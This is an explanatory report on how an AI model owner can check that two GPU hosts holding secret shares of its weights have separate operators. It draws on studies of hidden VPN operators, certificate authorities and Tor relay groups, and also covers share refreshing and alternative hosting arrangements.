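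Linux servers also keep lists of the keys that people can log in with, and an owner with administrator rights on its rented machines can read these lists. If the same outsider's key is listed at both hosts, its holder can log in to both, and the pair fails even if that person is an honest engineer at a software supplier.

Shared management tools are weaker evidence. Nebius publishes Soperator, a program for scheduling jobs on GPU clusters, and Nanos and colleagues found that two other clouds, Voltage Park and GCORE, rely on it. A customer of both Nebius and GCORE could see the same software at each. Anyone can download Soperator, so the match doesn't suggest that Nebius's staff can reach GCORE's machines. To check for such access, the owner would have to ask whether GCORE installs the updates itself.

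### Hidden families of VPN apps

In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) looked for VPN companies that appear separate but have one operator. They started with the 100 most downloaded VPN apps and excluded those from American companies, which left 50. They then picked 13 companies from this list that seemed related and deceptive, with 21 apps between them. Ten of the 13 fell into three families, whose apps had over 700 million downloads from Google's app store.

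The researchers chose the 13 because they looked suspicious, so the result can't show how common hidden operators are among VPN services. Their best leads came from company filings and the apps' code. Domain registrations provided very little because every company had hidden its details, and social media provided nothing.

Two apps can have similar code without sharing an operator, because a developer may copy a competitor's work or two companies may unknowingly hire the same developer. Mixon-Baca and colleagues therefore looked for shared servers. They extracted passwords built into the apps of three companies, Innovative Connecting, Autumn Breeze and Lemon Clove, and used them to connect to servers across the three brands, which confirmed that the brands shared infrastructure.

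A model owner could try something similar with a throwaway account that holds no share. If an access key from Alder also worked at Birch, the two would almost certainly have a common login system. The owner should get both hosts' permission first, because trying a key on another company's system may break the law.

In another family, two apps contained a file with the same meaningless name, which the researchers couldn't find anywhere else online. Such oddities are better evidence of a shared operator than popular software in common, which thousands of unrelated companies may use.

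Some operators disclose common ownership. Kape Technologies, for example, says on its website that it runs both ExpressVPN and Private Internet Access. The operators of the hidden families set up separate companies but shared code and servers between them. Mixon-Baca and colleagues suggest that they did this to save money, since one app and one team cost less than several. A GPU operator would have the same reason to share code and servers.

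### Who runs a certificate authority

A certificate authority is a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Its own certificates often carry the name of a brand or a former owner instead of the company that now controls the secret keys. *What's in a Name?* (Ma, Mason and colleagues, 2021) describes Fides, a program that helps identify the company in control.

The researchers collected 2.9 billion certificates and 1,266 audit statements. Fides looks for three kinds of connection between authorities:

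- They issue certificates with the same internal structure, which depends on their software and its settings.
- They use the same servers to support those certificates.
- The same audits cover them.

Fides links two authorities only if at least two kinds of evidence agree. This rule removed many doubtful links. Another kind of evidence supported 99% of the links based on certificate structure, but only 39% of those based on servers and 12% of those based on audits.

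The researchers used the program to correct the operator's name for 241 certificates in a database that browser makers use. They also named operators for 651 certificates that the database didn't cover.

Fides was tested on 150 certificate issuers from 28 reports in which the maintainers of a browser's list of trusted authorities had already investigated who was responsible. It identified the operators of 48 issuers (32%), and all 48 were right. Many of the others had never issued a public certificate, but even among active issuers, Fides identified the operators of only 47%. Its matches were therefore reliable, but it missed so many operators that finding no match was little evidence that two issuers were run by different operators. The same is probably true of the signs a model owner can collect.

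One of the matches was a white-label service much like those in GPU hosting. Web.com sells certificates under its own brand, and a larger authority, Sectigo, runs the service. Of the 540 certificate structures that Fides recorded for Web.com, 391 also appeared at Sectigo, and the two used the same internet addresses.

Two of the program's groups were wrong. It linked Google with the certificate authority GlobalSign because Google had bought two of GlobalSign's certificates in 2016, and traces of GlobalSign's operation remained. It linked Amazon with GoDaddy for a similar reason. A GPU server that one host bought second-hand from another could cause the same mistake, so the owner should record the date of every trace.

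### Groups of Tor relays

The Tor network hides which websites people visit, normally by sending their traffic through three relays, which are servers run by volunteers. The operator of the first relay can see who the user is, and the operator of the last can see which website they want, so somebody who runs both can connect the two. Operators are supposed to declare which relays they run, and Tor never puts two relays declared as belonging to the same operator on one route. This rule can't protect users from an operator who doesn't declare their relays.

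Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, searched nine years of archived data for such operators. They noted whether each relay was online each hour and placed relays with similar histories side by side, since a person with many relays tends to restart them together. They also looked for sudden arrivals and departures and for similar settings. They listed the 20 most interesting cases, and the largest group had 4,615 relays, all in Google's cloud.

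Unconnected operators can also make the same change at about the same time. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, the Tor Project asked operators to replace their keys, and most of those who did so acted within two days. *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 operators who together ran 1,379 relays. Most updated their relays by hand, often when the Tor Project announced a new version. The project also rejects relays with expired software, which in the worst case removed about 10% of all relays.

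Winter and colleagues' comparisons missed one group of relays that was sending Bitcoin users to fake websites. The relays had joined gradually and had little in common. The researchers found the group only because a separate test showed that its relays were tampering with web traffic in the same way. A model owner can't rely on a similar test to catch a GPU operator, because the operator can copy a share without changing anything the owner can see.

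Tor's staff missed another group for a long time because they had an innocent explanation for its behavior. *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022) reports that in December 2020 the staff noticed dozens of relays joining at exactly midnight on the first day of a month and guessed that the cause was a software bug. In October 2021, an anonymous tip led them to the group, known as KAX17, and the monthly arrivals stopped once they were watching it closely.

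By then KAX17 had been active for months and perhaps years. *Someone Is Running Lots of Tor Relays* (Schneier, 2021) cites an estimate that at one point a Tor user had a 16% chance of entering the network through a KAX17 relay and a 35% chance of passing through one in the middle. A model owner that decides a sign is probably innocent should write down which check would confirm this and do it by a fixed date.

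### What these studies mean for GPU hosting

No published study appears to have searched systematically for hidden common operators among GPU hosts. The closest is the survey by Nanos and colleagues, which rated 84 GPU clouds in 2025. Its address lookups were meant to expose resellers, not hosts that share an operator, and each test lasted only about five days, too short to compare patterns of outages.

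A model owner can use the methods from the other studies more easily than they can get comparable data. They can require two independent kinds of evidence, give shared unusual details more weight than shared popular software, and keep a history of both services. But Tor publishes a list of working relays every hour, certificates go into public logs, and anyone can download a VPN app and examine its code. Customers usually can't access a GPU host's management software, and the host's status page shows only the outages the host chooses to report.

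Unlike these researchers, the owner is a paying customer with a contract, so it can ask both hosts for an explanation and leave if they won't give one.

### When outages happen together

Suppose Alder and Birch each have ten one-hour outages a year, at random hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so each of Alder's outages has about a 10 in 8,760 chance of falling in the same hour as one of Birch's. The expected number of matches in a year is:

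10 × 10 / 8,760 = 0.0114

That is about one chance match every 88 years. The probability of two or more in a single year is roughly 0.0114² / 2, or one in 15,000, so two matches in a year call for an explanation.

This calculation assumes that each outage fills exactly one clock hour. If outages can begin at any minute, two overlap whenever they start within an hour of each other. The expected number of overlaps is then about 0.023 a year, and the chance of at least two overlaps in a year is about one in 4,000.

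Winter and colleagues compared relays by correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite histories to 1 for identical ones. For two hosts that are nearly always online, counting matching outages is clearer. If two of the ten outages matched, the correlation over the year would be only about 0.2, which looks weak even though two matches would almost never happen by chance.

The owner should leave planned maintenance out of the count, because hosts don't schedule it at random. If both hosts did all their maintenance in the same four hours every Sunday night, it would fall within only 208 hours a year. Ten one-hour interruptions at each host would produce about 100 / 208 matches a year by chance, or roughly one every two years.

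An owner that monitors many hosts should also expect more coincidental matches. Twenty hosts make 190 pairs, which would produce about two matches a year in total even if every outage were random.

Even when chance is ruled out, matching outages may have a cause other than a common operator. The hosts may share a power grid, as Amazon and Microsoft did in the 2011 Dublin outage, or a software supplier that sent both the same faulty update. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pairs with separate operators have two matching outages in a year for such reasons, compared with 20% of pairs with a common operator. Two matching outages would then raise the 10% chance of a common operator used in earlier examples to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.045), or about 31%, so separate operators would still be more likely.

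To find the cause, the owner should record what failed as well as when:

- If both machines lost power, the electricity company or other tenants nearby can say whether the whole area was affected.
- If the machines kept running but nobody could reach them, the network is a more likely cause. The owner can tell from the machines' uptime, meaning the time since their last restart.
- If the machines and network worked but customers couldn't log in at either host, the hosts may have a common login system. This is the most worrying case, because that system would be a risk group of one.

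Matching uptimes can be a clue that two hosts have the same operator. *TorMult* (2023), a study of an attack on Tor, used identical uptimes as one of the signs that several relays were on the same machine. For two GPU hosts, restarts within the same minute would be suspicious, but restarts on the same day might only mean that both installed an urgent update.

The owner's monitoring equipment can also create a false match. If one computer monitors both hosts and loses its internet connection, both will seem to go down at once. The owner should monitor them from at least two networks that don't belong to either host.

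Outages at different times are only weak evidence of separate operators, because one company's sites can have unrelated power failures.

### How hosts stop being separate

Two hosts that passed every check before the contract can later come under the same operator, most simply when one company buys another. In the certificate business, the Chinese company WoSign finished buying StartCom, an Israeli competitor, on November 1, 2015. Ma, Mason and colleagues recount that the first public sign came in July 2016, when it emerged that StartCom could issue certificates signed by WoSign. Browser makers were then discussing whether to stop trusting WoSign, which could have kept issuing trusted certificates through StartCom.

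Even a public purchase can take a long time to appear in ownership records. The certificate authority DigiCert took over QuoVadis's operations in January 2019, but the browser makers' database still listed them as separate owners in July 2020. A model owner who relied on such a database would have treated the two companies as independent for 18 months after the takeover.

Two hosts can come to share an operator without any change of ownership if one of them starts renting extra machines. Alder might run its own machines when it signs the contract, then run out of capacity six months later and start renting more from Cedar. If Birch already rents from Cedar, the next server Alder gives the model owner may have the same operator as Birch's.

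A change of managed-service provider, the outside firm that looks after a host's systems, is easier to miss. Alder might hire a firm in January and Birch might hire the same one in June. Neither hire is unusual, and the hosts may not know about each other, so only the owner, who receives both notices, can see the overlap.

| Event | What the owner should check again |
|---|---|
| A host, operator or important supplier changes owner or goes bankrupt | Parent companies and administrators |
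| A host opens a new site or moves the share | Who runs the new machines, and their addresses and processor IDs |
| A host runs out of capacity or has a long outage | Whether it has moved any work to a supplier |
| A host changes its managed-service provider, repair contractor or login system | Who now has access at both hosts |
| An administrator leaves one host for the other | When the old access ended, and whether anyone has refreshed the shares since |
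| Two unplanned outages overlap within a year | Which part failed at each host |
| The same key, account or person turns up at both hosts | Everything, after the owner has stopped sending new shares |

The owner should look up addresses, processor IDs and parent companies every few months, even if nothing seems to have changed. The notices that the contract requires aren't enough on their own, because a host may not hear that its supplier has hired a new contractor.

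### What to do after finding a common operator

Some findings need to be explained before the owner acts on them. When Tor's staff find undeclared relays that seem to have the same operator, they first try to solve the problem with that operator, because a missing declaration may be a mistake. They recommend removing the relays if that fails or if the behavior is plainly malicious.

A model owner should also ask the hosts whether they share an operator, but only after it has stopped sending new shares and saved its evidence. Pausing interrupts some service needlessly if the suspicion is wrong, but waiting gives the operator more time with both shares if it is right.

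1. **Stop sending new shares.** The owner should shut down the model at both hosts and turn off anything that creates shares automatically, such as scheduled backups and refreshes. A refresh at this point would only give the common operator a new pair.
2. **Preserve the logs.** The owner should first copy its own records, including attestation reports, network addresses and login histories. It should then ask both hosts in writing to keep their access logs, badge records and support tickets, because many systems delete old logs automatically.
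3. **Move one share.** The owner should choose a new host and check it against the one that stays. The old host shouldn't forward its share, since it could keep a copy that matches the share at the remaining host. The owner should split its own copy of the weights again and send new shares to both.
4. **Establish who had access.** The owner needs the date when one operator could first reach both shares and the date when that stopped. It should then ask for everybody who could have reached both in between, including people with no recorded logins.

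For example, Birch might have moved its share to Cedar's machines on June 3, when Alder's share was already there. If the owner removed one share on September 10, Cedar's staff had 99 days when they could have copied both shares. The owner can compare logins from that period with support tickets and ask about any login without a matching ticket.

Logs can prove that somebody opened a share, but somebody may also have opened one without leaving a record. If both shares stayed inside properly attested trusted execution environments throughout, theft is less likely. Otherwise the owner should plan as though a copy of the weights may exist, even if it finds no sign of one.

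### Refreshing the shares

To refresh the shares, the owner adds a random number to one and subtracts it from the other. With the shares 201 and 92 from the first section, which stand for the weight 37, and a random number of 58, the result modulo 256 is:

201 + 58 = 259, which becomes 3

92 − 58 = 34

The new shares, 3 and 34, still add up to 37. A thief who copied 201 before the refresh and 34 afterwards would add them to get 235, and could learn nothing about the weight from that without the random number 58.

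*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes the general method. A secret's life is divided into periods and the shares are refreshed at the start of each one, so a thief has to collect enough shares within a single period. In the paper's example, weekly refreshes give a thief one week to break into enough servers instead of the five years the secret has to last.

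Their method works with any number of servers. Each share is a point on a polynomial f, and the secret is f(0). To refresh the shares, each server picks a random polynomial that equals zero at zero and sends each of the other servers its point on that polynomial. Each server then adds the points it receives to its old share. The new polynomial still equals the secret at zero, because all the polynomials added to f equal zero there. *Pivot* (2026), which uses the same method for a different kind of cryptography, explains that every server contributes so that nobody has to trust any one server to choose the random numbers.

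Herzberg and colleagues count a server that an attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in both the old period and the new one. An intruder at Birch on the day of a refresh could see both its old and new shares, and could combine either one with Alder's share from the same period.

The full guarantee also requires that attackers control fewer than half of the servers in any period, which is impossible if one of two hosts is dishonest. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) covers refreshing shares when most of the servers may be dishonest. With two hosts, refreshing the shares using random numbers from the owner can still keep the weights secret from a thief who has one share. A dishonest host could damage the weights by changing its share, but the owner could rebuild them from its own copy.

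Refreshing can't help if someone has already combined the old shares to get the weights, or has kept both and can still combine them. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a paper on digital signatures, describes old shares as useless after a refresh. That is true of one old share without its partner, but both old shares together still give the weights, just as 201 and 92 will always add up to 37.

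The hosts therefore have to erase the old shares, including copies in backups, in virtual machine snapshots and on disks sent for repair. They also have to erase the random numbers, since a thief with 201 and 58 can work out the new share, 3. In *Pivot*, the old shares stay in use until the new ones are ready, and honest servers erase them only after the change. Each host briefly has both, so the owner should confirm that the model works with the new shares and then have the old ones erased immediately.

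The owner can't check from outside that a host has erased every copy. But the owner can make stored copies useless by encrypting each share with a key that only the owner controls and destroying the key after the refresh. This doesn't protect against copies taken from memory while the share was in use. If Cedar's staff could have copied both shares that way, no later refresh can make those weights safe again.

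## Hosting arrangements that need less proof of independence

An operator that secretly runs several hosts can rebuild the weights only if those hosts together hold enough shares. The model owner can therefore choose an arrangement in which one mistake about who runs the hosts doesn't expose the weights. Each arrangement has drawbacks, and some move the risk to another group of people.

| Arrangement | What the owner must still establish | Main cost | What remains shared |
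|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside hosts | The hosts have different operators | The checks described so far | Chip makers and the owner's staff |
| One share on the owner's machines | No outside operator can reach those machines | The owner's own GPUs, unless the shares are only a backup | The owner's staff and setup process |
| Two neighboring data centers | Separate staff run the two buildings | Finding or building such a pair | Local government, often the power grid |
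| Two parties' own servers in one rented building | The landlord can't tamper with both servers | Buying and guarding the servers | The landlord |
| Three outside hosts, any two shares enough | All three hosts have different operators | A third host | Chip makers and the owner's staff |
| Three outside hosts, all shares required | The three hosts have at least two operators between them | A third host, slower computation and more outages | Chip makers and the owner's staff |
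| Trusted execution environments (TEEs) from two makers | Each share is inside a genuine, up-to-date TEE | Some slowdown and less choice of hardware | Usually Nvidia's GPUs |

### Keeping one share on the owner's machines

Suppose the owner splits each weight into three shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it. For the weight 37 from the first section, the shares could be 201, 150 and 198, which add up to 549, or 37 modulo 256. Alder gets 201, Birch gets 150, and the owner keeps 198. If Cedar secretly runs both hosts, its staff can add 201 and 150 to get 95 modulo 256. That sum reveals nothing about the weight, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 255.

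The owner then doesn't need to compare Alder with Birch. It could even drop one of them and use two shares, one at the remaining host and one in-house. But it has to make sure that no outside operator can reach its own machines, which rules out a server in a rented cloud account.

Running a model this way takes a lot of hardware. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie et al., 2024) describes a system that checks whether a new eye scan matches any scan in a secret-shared database. Even in the system's most efficient version, each party does as much multiplication as an unprotected search would take. Running a language model is also mostly multiplication, so an owner with enough GPUs to compute on one share could probably run the whole model on them, unprotected and much faster. Computing with an in-house share makes sense mainly when the owner has something else to protect, such as customers'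 prompts that it has promised not to read.

For a stored backup, the owner can generate the in-house share from a short random key and keep only the key, which takes almost no storage. The other share is then an encrypted copy of the weights, and one host is enough to store it. The owner hardly needs to know who runs that host, but will lose the backup if it loses the key.

Splitting the weights makes the owner's own company a better target for a thief, because whoever runs the splitting program has access to the whole model. If the program uses predictable random numbers, or somebody keeps a copy of them, a single outside share may be enough to work out the weights.

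The owner's accounts with the hosts are another weak point. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes an app developer who splits users' secret keys between several clouds but controls all the cloud accounts. Anyone who steals the developer's credentials can recover every key. A model owner can control all the accounts because it is entitled to see its own weights, but one stolen password could expose all the shares. To reduce this risk, the owner can give each account to a different employee and split the weights on a computer with no network connection.

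Dauterman and colleagues found a similar weakness at companies that hold cryptocurrency keys for customers. These companies split each key between several devices, but a single company installs all of them, so customers are safe only if that company was honest during setup. The company can lock itself out afterward to guard against later break-ins, but then it can't fix bugs.

### Why speed favors hosts that are close together

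Two servers that compute on shares spend much of their time waiting for each other's messages. In the eye-scan system, checking whether one 16-bit number is negative takes 15 sequential rounds of messages. If each round takes one round trip through fiber, the 15 rounds would take at least 44 milliseconds between hosts 290 km apart, the minimum distance in the earlier location example. At 200 meters, they would take about 0.03 milliseconds, plus equipment delays. A language model needs many such steps for every token.

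Placing hosts far apart can also be expensive. Kaviani and colleagues list fees of 8.5 to 9 cents per gigabyte leaving Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. At those prices, the 12 to 19 gigabytes that SIGMA sends for each pass through a model would cost between $1 and $1.70. If every token takes one pass, a 500-token reply would cost more than $500 in transfer fees. GPU clouds may charge less, but SIGMA would still send the same amount of data.

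A model owner who needs separate operators has reason to choose hosts that are far apart. Distant hosts are less likely to share a landlord, guards or repair staff, and hosts in different countries are harder for one government to compel. Distant hosts are also easier to tell apart with the location tests described earlier.

### Separate operators in the same neighborhood

Liu and colleagues propose three ways to get a fast connection without giving one company control of both sides.

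In the first arrangement, two large companies build small data centers near each other, for example in the same city block. Each company has its own employees run its machines and guard its building, and nobody works for both. A 150-meter cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, so the companies could connect each server directly to its counterpart, with several cables if necessary. Both sites would normally be under the same government, so for parties who don't trust each other's governments, Liu and colleagues suggest placing the data centers on either side of a national border.

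Few model owners could build a data center for this purpose. In the second design, two companies with such neighboring sites sell the arrangement as a service, and each customer sends one share to each company. The initial transfer can go over the internet because its size depends only on the data. The much heavier traffic during the computation stays on the short cables. Liu and colleagues knew of no such service in 2025. A model owner who found one would still have to check that the two companies' staff and contractors are separate, but would have only two known buildings to inspect.

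The third design is possible today. Each party puts its own server in the same colocation building and pays the landlord for a direct cable between them. The landlord's technicians could tamper with both servers, so Liu and colleagues suggest a tamper-proof cage with sensors that erase the server's memory, cut its power or destroy it if somebody breaks in. They leave the cage's design to future research and mention guards as an alternative. Until the owner has a cage or guards it trusts, this arrangement fails the earlier test for privileged staff.

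An owner that buys its own servers could instead put them in two buildings with different landlords. No host could then secretly rent the machines from somebody else, and the owner would mainly have to check who can enter the buildings. If the buildings are close together, the connection between the servers could still be fast.

### What Liu and colleagues measured

Liu and colleagues connected two servers directly by cable and had them multiply a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix by a list of 1,024 numbers. One server supplied the matrix and the other the list, and neither was supposed to learn the other's numbers. The researchers first ran existing software over a 10-gigabit connection, then rewrote it for a 200-gigabit connection that bypasses the operating system.

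| Method | Software | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a calculation step by step and the other carries it out | EMP-Toolkit | About 4.5 times |
| Secret sharing | MP-SPDZ | About 10 times |

Most of the gain came from rewriting the software. For garbled circuits, the faster network card made little difference by itself. For secret sharing, the first version that bypassed the operating system was about four times slower than the original.

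These figures don't measure how fast a large model would run. The programs used one processor core on each side and no GPUs. The matrix had about a million entries, while a model with 70 billion parameters has about 67,000 times as many. Das and colleagues projected 115 seconds per token for a model of that size. Even if the tenfold gain applied in full, each token would take more than 11 seconds.

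The tests also didn't compare distant hosts with nearby ones, because the servers were next to each other in every test. Liu and colleagues estimate that moving distant parties onto a fast local network could make the work up to a thousand times faster, but they call this estimate optimistic. It multiplies three factors of ten. Only one comes from their own tests. Another comes from earlier research, and the third assumes the software could use many processor cores at once.

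### Adding a third host

Adding a third host can make it more or less dangerous for hosts to have the same operator, depending on how many shares it takes to rebuild the weights. The table shows who could rebuild them alone and the chance that a thief gets enough shares in a year, using the earlier illustrative figure of 2% for each operator.

| Who runs the three hosts | Any two shares are enough | All three shares are required |
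|---|---|---|
| Three separate operators | Nobody alone; 0.0012 | Nobody alone; 0.000008 |
| One operator behind two hosts, another behind the third | The common operator; 0.02 | Nobody alone; 0.0004 |
| One operator behind all three | The common operator; 0.02 | The common operator; 0.02 |

If a thief needs all three shares, the owner can be wrong about one pair of hosts and still have the same protection as with two separate hosts, for which the yearly risk was also 0.0004. If any two shares are enough, the owner has to be right about all three pairs. Even with separate operators, the risk is about three times as high as with two hosts, because a thief can choose among three pairs. Keeping one share in-house doesn't help, since a thief needs only the two outside shares.

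The eye-scan system in World ID, a service that lets people prove online that they are human and have signed up only once, went through this change. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a summary of a security audit, explains that the second version went from two servers to three and used a different sharing scheme. In the three-party scheme that Bloemen and colleagues describe, any two parties could rebuild an eye scan, so adding a server didn't increase the number of operators who would have to collude.

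The weaker scheme is popular because it is fast. If at most one of three parties is dishonest, the parties can multiply two long lists of numbers and add up the results with no more communication than a single multiplication. Bloemen and colleagues estimate that searching a million eye scans this way takes 2 megabytes of traffic, compared with about 3 gigabytes for a method that works bit by bit.

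Protecting against two dishonest parties out of three generally requires more complex protocols and more data. In *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) report that time and traffic often grow faster than the number of parties, and that widely used software works best with two or three. They recommend the smallest group that meets the security requirements. They also distinguish between parties that follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see and parties that may send false messages. Protection against false messages adds overhead, and the system that Bloemen and colleagues tested doesn't include it.

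Requiring all three shares also makes outages more likely, but this matters less for a backup. The hosts don't have to compute anything, so requiring all three shares doesn't slow a model down. The owner still needs another copy in case one host loses its share.

### TEEs from different makers

An owner who can't rule out a common operator can make the shares harder for that operator to read. Alder could keep its share inside an Intel TEE and Birch could keep its share inside an AMD one. Cedar's staff could then use a flaw in Intel's design to read Alder's share, but they would still need a way into Birch's. *CoVault* (2022), a system for analyzing personal data, similarly combines multi-party computation with TEEs.

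This second barrier adds little computing time compared with computing on shares. Bloemen and colleagues cite earlier tests on a database of 8,000 people, in which a TEE found duplicates in 50 milliseconds. A method that computes on encrypted data took 40 seconds, and two-party computation was even slower.

The two barriers aren't fully independent. A device that reads memory traffic may work against both makers' processors, and an operator that runs both hosts can try it at both. Some TEEs also come from the cloud company itself. A customer who uses Amazon's Nitro, for example, has to trust Amazon for both the machine and the signed statement about it.

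### Setting up separate parties across clouds

Dauterman and colleagues use TEEs to let outsiders check a system that one developer has set up on several clouds. The developer installs the same small control program in a TEE on each cloud and can keep one share on an ordinary server of its own. Later updates work like this:

1. The developer publishes the new code, signs it and sends it to each TEE.
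2. The control program checks the signature and tells users the code's hash.
3. It adds the hash to a log that nobody can edit without detection.
4. It runs the new code in a sandbox, which keeps the code from changing the log.
5. Users compare the hashes from all the TEEs with the published code.

In a test on one Amazon server, a step in producing a digital signature took 15.8 milliseconds instead of 10.2. Most of the extra time came from the sandbox. Dauterman and colleagues recommend that different parties use different kinds of TEE, but their prototype supported only Nitro.

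A model owner could use this method to check that nobody, including its own engineers, has secretly replaced the software that handles a share. Matching hashes show that the TEEs report the same code, not who runs the machines, so two TEEs in one rack with the same administrators would pass. The method also can't detect a backdoor that every reviewer of the published code has missed.

In *Flock*, a system by Kaviani and colleagues, each user's app opens the cloud accounts instead of the developer. The app fills in the registration forms for several clouds automatically, then starts a small program on each cloud. The developer runs one party but can't log in to the others. In tests on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, *Flock* took about 5% longer on average than ordinary rented servers. It cost 2.27 times as much as fully busy servers would, but less than mostly idle ones would.

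The system in *Flock* suits small secrets, so an owner could use one like it to store the key to an encrypted backup. Recovering a secret of 1,024 bytes took about a third of a second, but decrypting just 1,024 bits without revealing the key to any party took 22 seconds. The cloud programs in the tests had at most about 3.5 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large model.

*Flock* doesn't check who operates a cloud. If an owner replaced the three large clouds with two GPU brands that both rent from Cedar, the app would still open two accounts, and Cedar could access both parties.

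### How real projects chose a second party

Several organizations already run systems with separate parties, though for statistics and identity checks instead of model weights. Jones and Geoghegan (2026) write in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that the hardest problem was finding an independent organization willing to run the second server. Their employer, ISRG, the nonprofit that worked on the COVID-19 statistics project described earlier, now offers to run one server through its Divvi Up service while the customer runs the other. Divvi Up has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years.

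Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, estimate that running the second server on Amazon's cloud would cost only about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week. Divvi Up keeps costs down by computing only sums, counts and similar statistics, so a model owner couldn't use it to run a language model.

Mozilla uses Divvi Up to collect statistics from its Firefox browser. According to Pitman (2023), *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, one share of each report goes to ISRG and the other to a server run by Mozilla. An organization can therefore hold one share itself, although in this case the secrets belong to Firefox's users, not Mozilla. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) says the company wanted an independent partner whose reputation would suffer if it cheated.

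The choice of partner doesn't determine whose machines hold the shares. Mozilla lists both Amazon and Google as hosting providers but doesn't link either to this server. ISRG's cost estimate is for Amazon, though it may not describe the Firefox system. These documents therefore don't rule out both servers being on Amazon's cloud.

The answer was clearer for the COVID-19 project, which used both Amazon's cloud and Google's. ISRG ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. Geoghegan recalls that tests were hard to organize because the partners had no common release process or even a shared calendar. He also warns that each account and permission needed to connect the two clouds could introduce a security hole. The system was being shut down after the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, according to ISRG's *prio-server* page.

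World ID chose four organizations to run the servers. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names them as the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea and a research center at UC Berkeley. The two organizations behind World ID run none of the servers. The operators seem varied, but Bloemen and colleagues expected the parties' machines to be in the same data center for speed. If the four organizations rent those machines from one cloud, that cloud's staff could reach all the shares.

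Blockchain projects can have the same problem. Dauterman and colleagues describe companies such as Blockdaemon that run servers for many participants in a blockchain, a shared database that is supposed to have no central controller. Each participant may be a separate organization, but an intruder at Blockdaemon could take over a significant fraction of the blockchain's servers at once.
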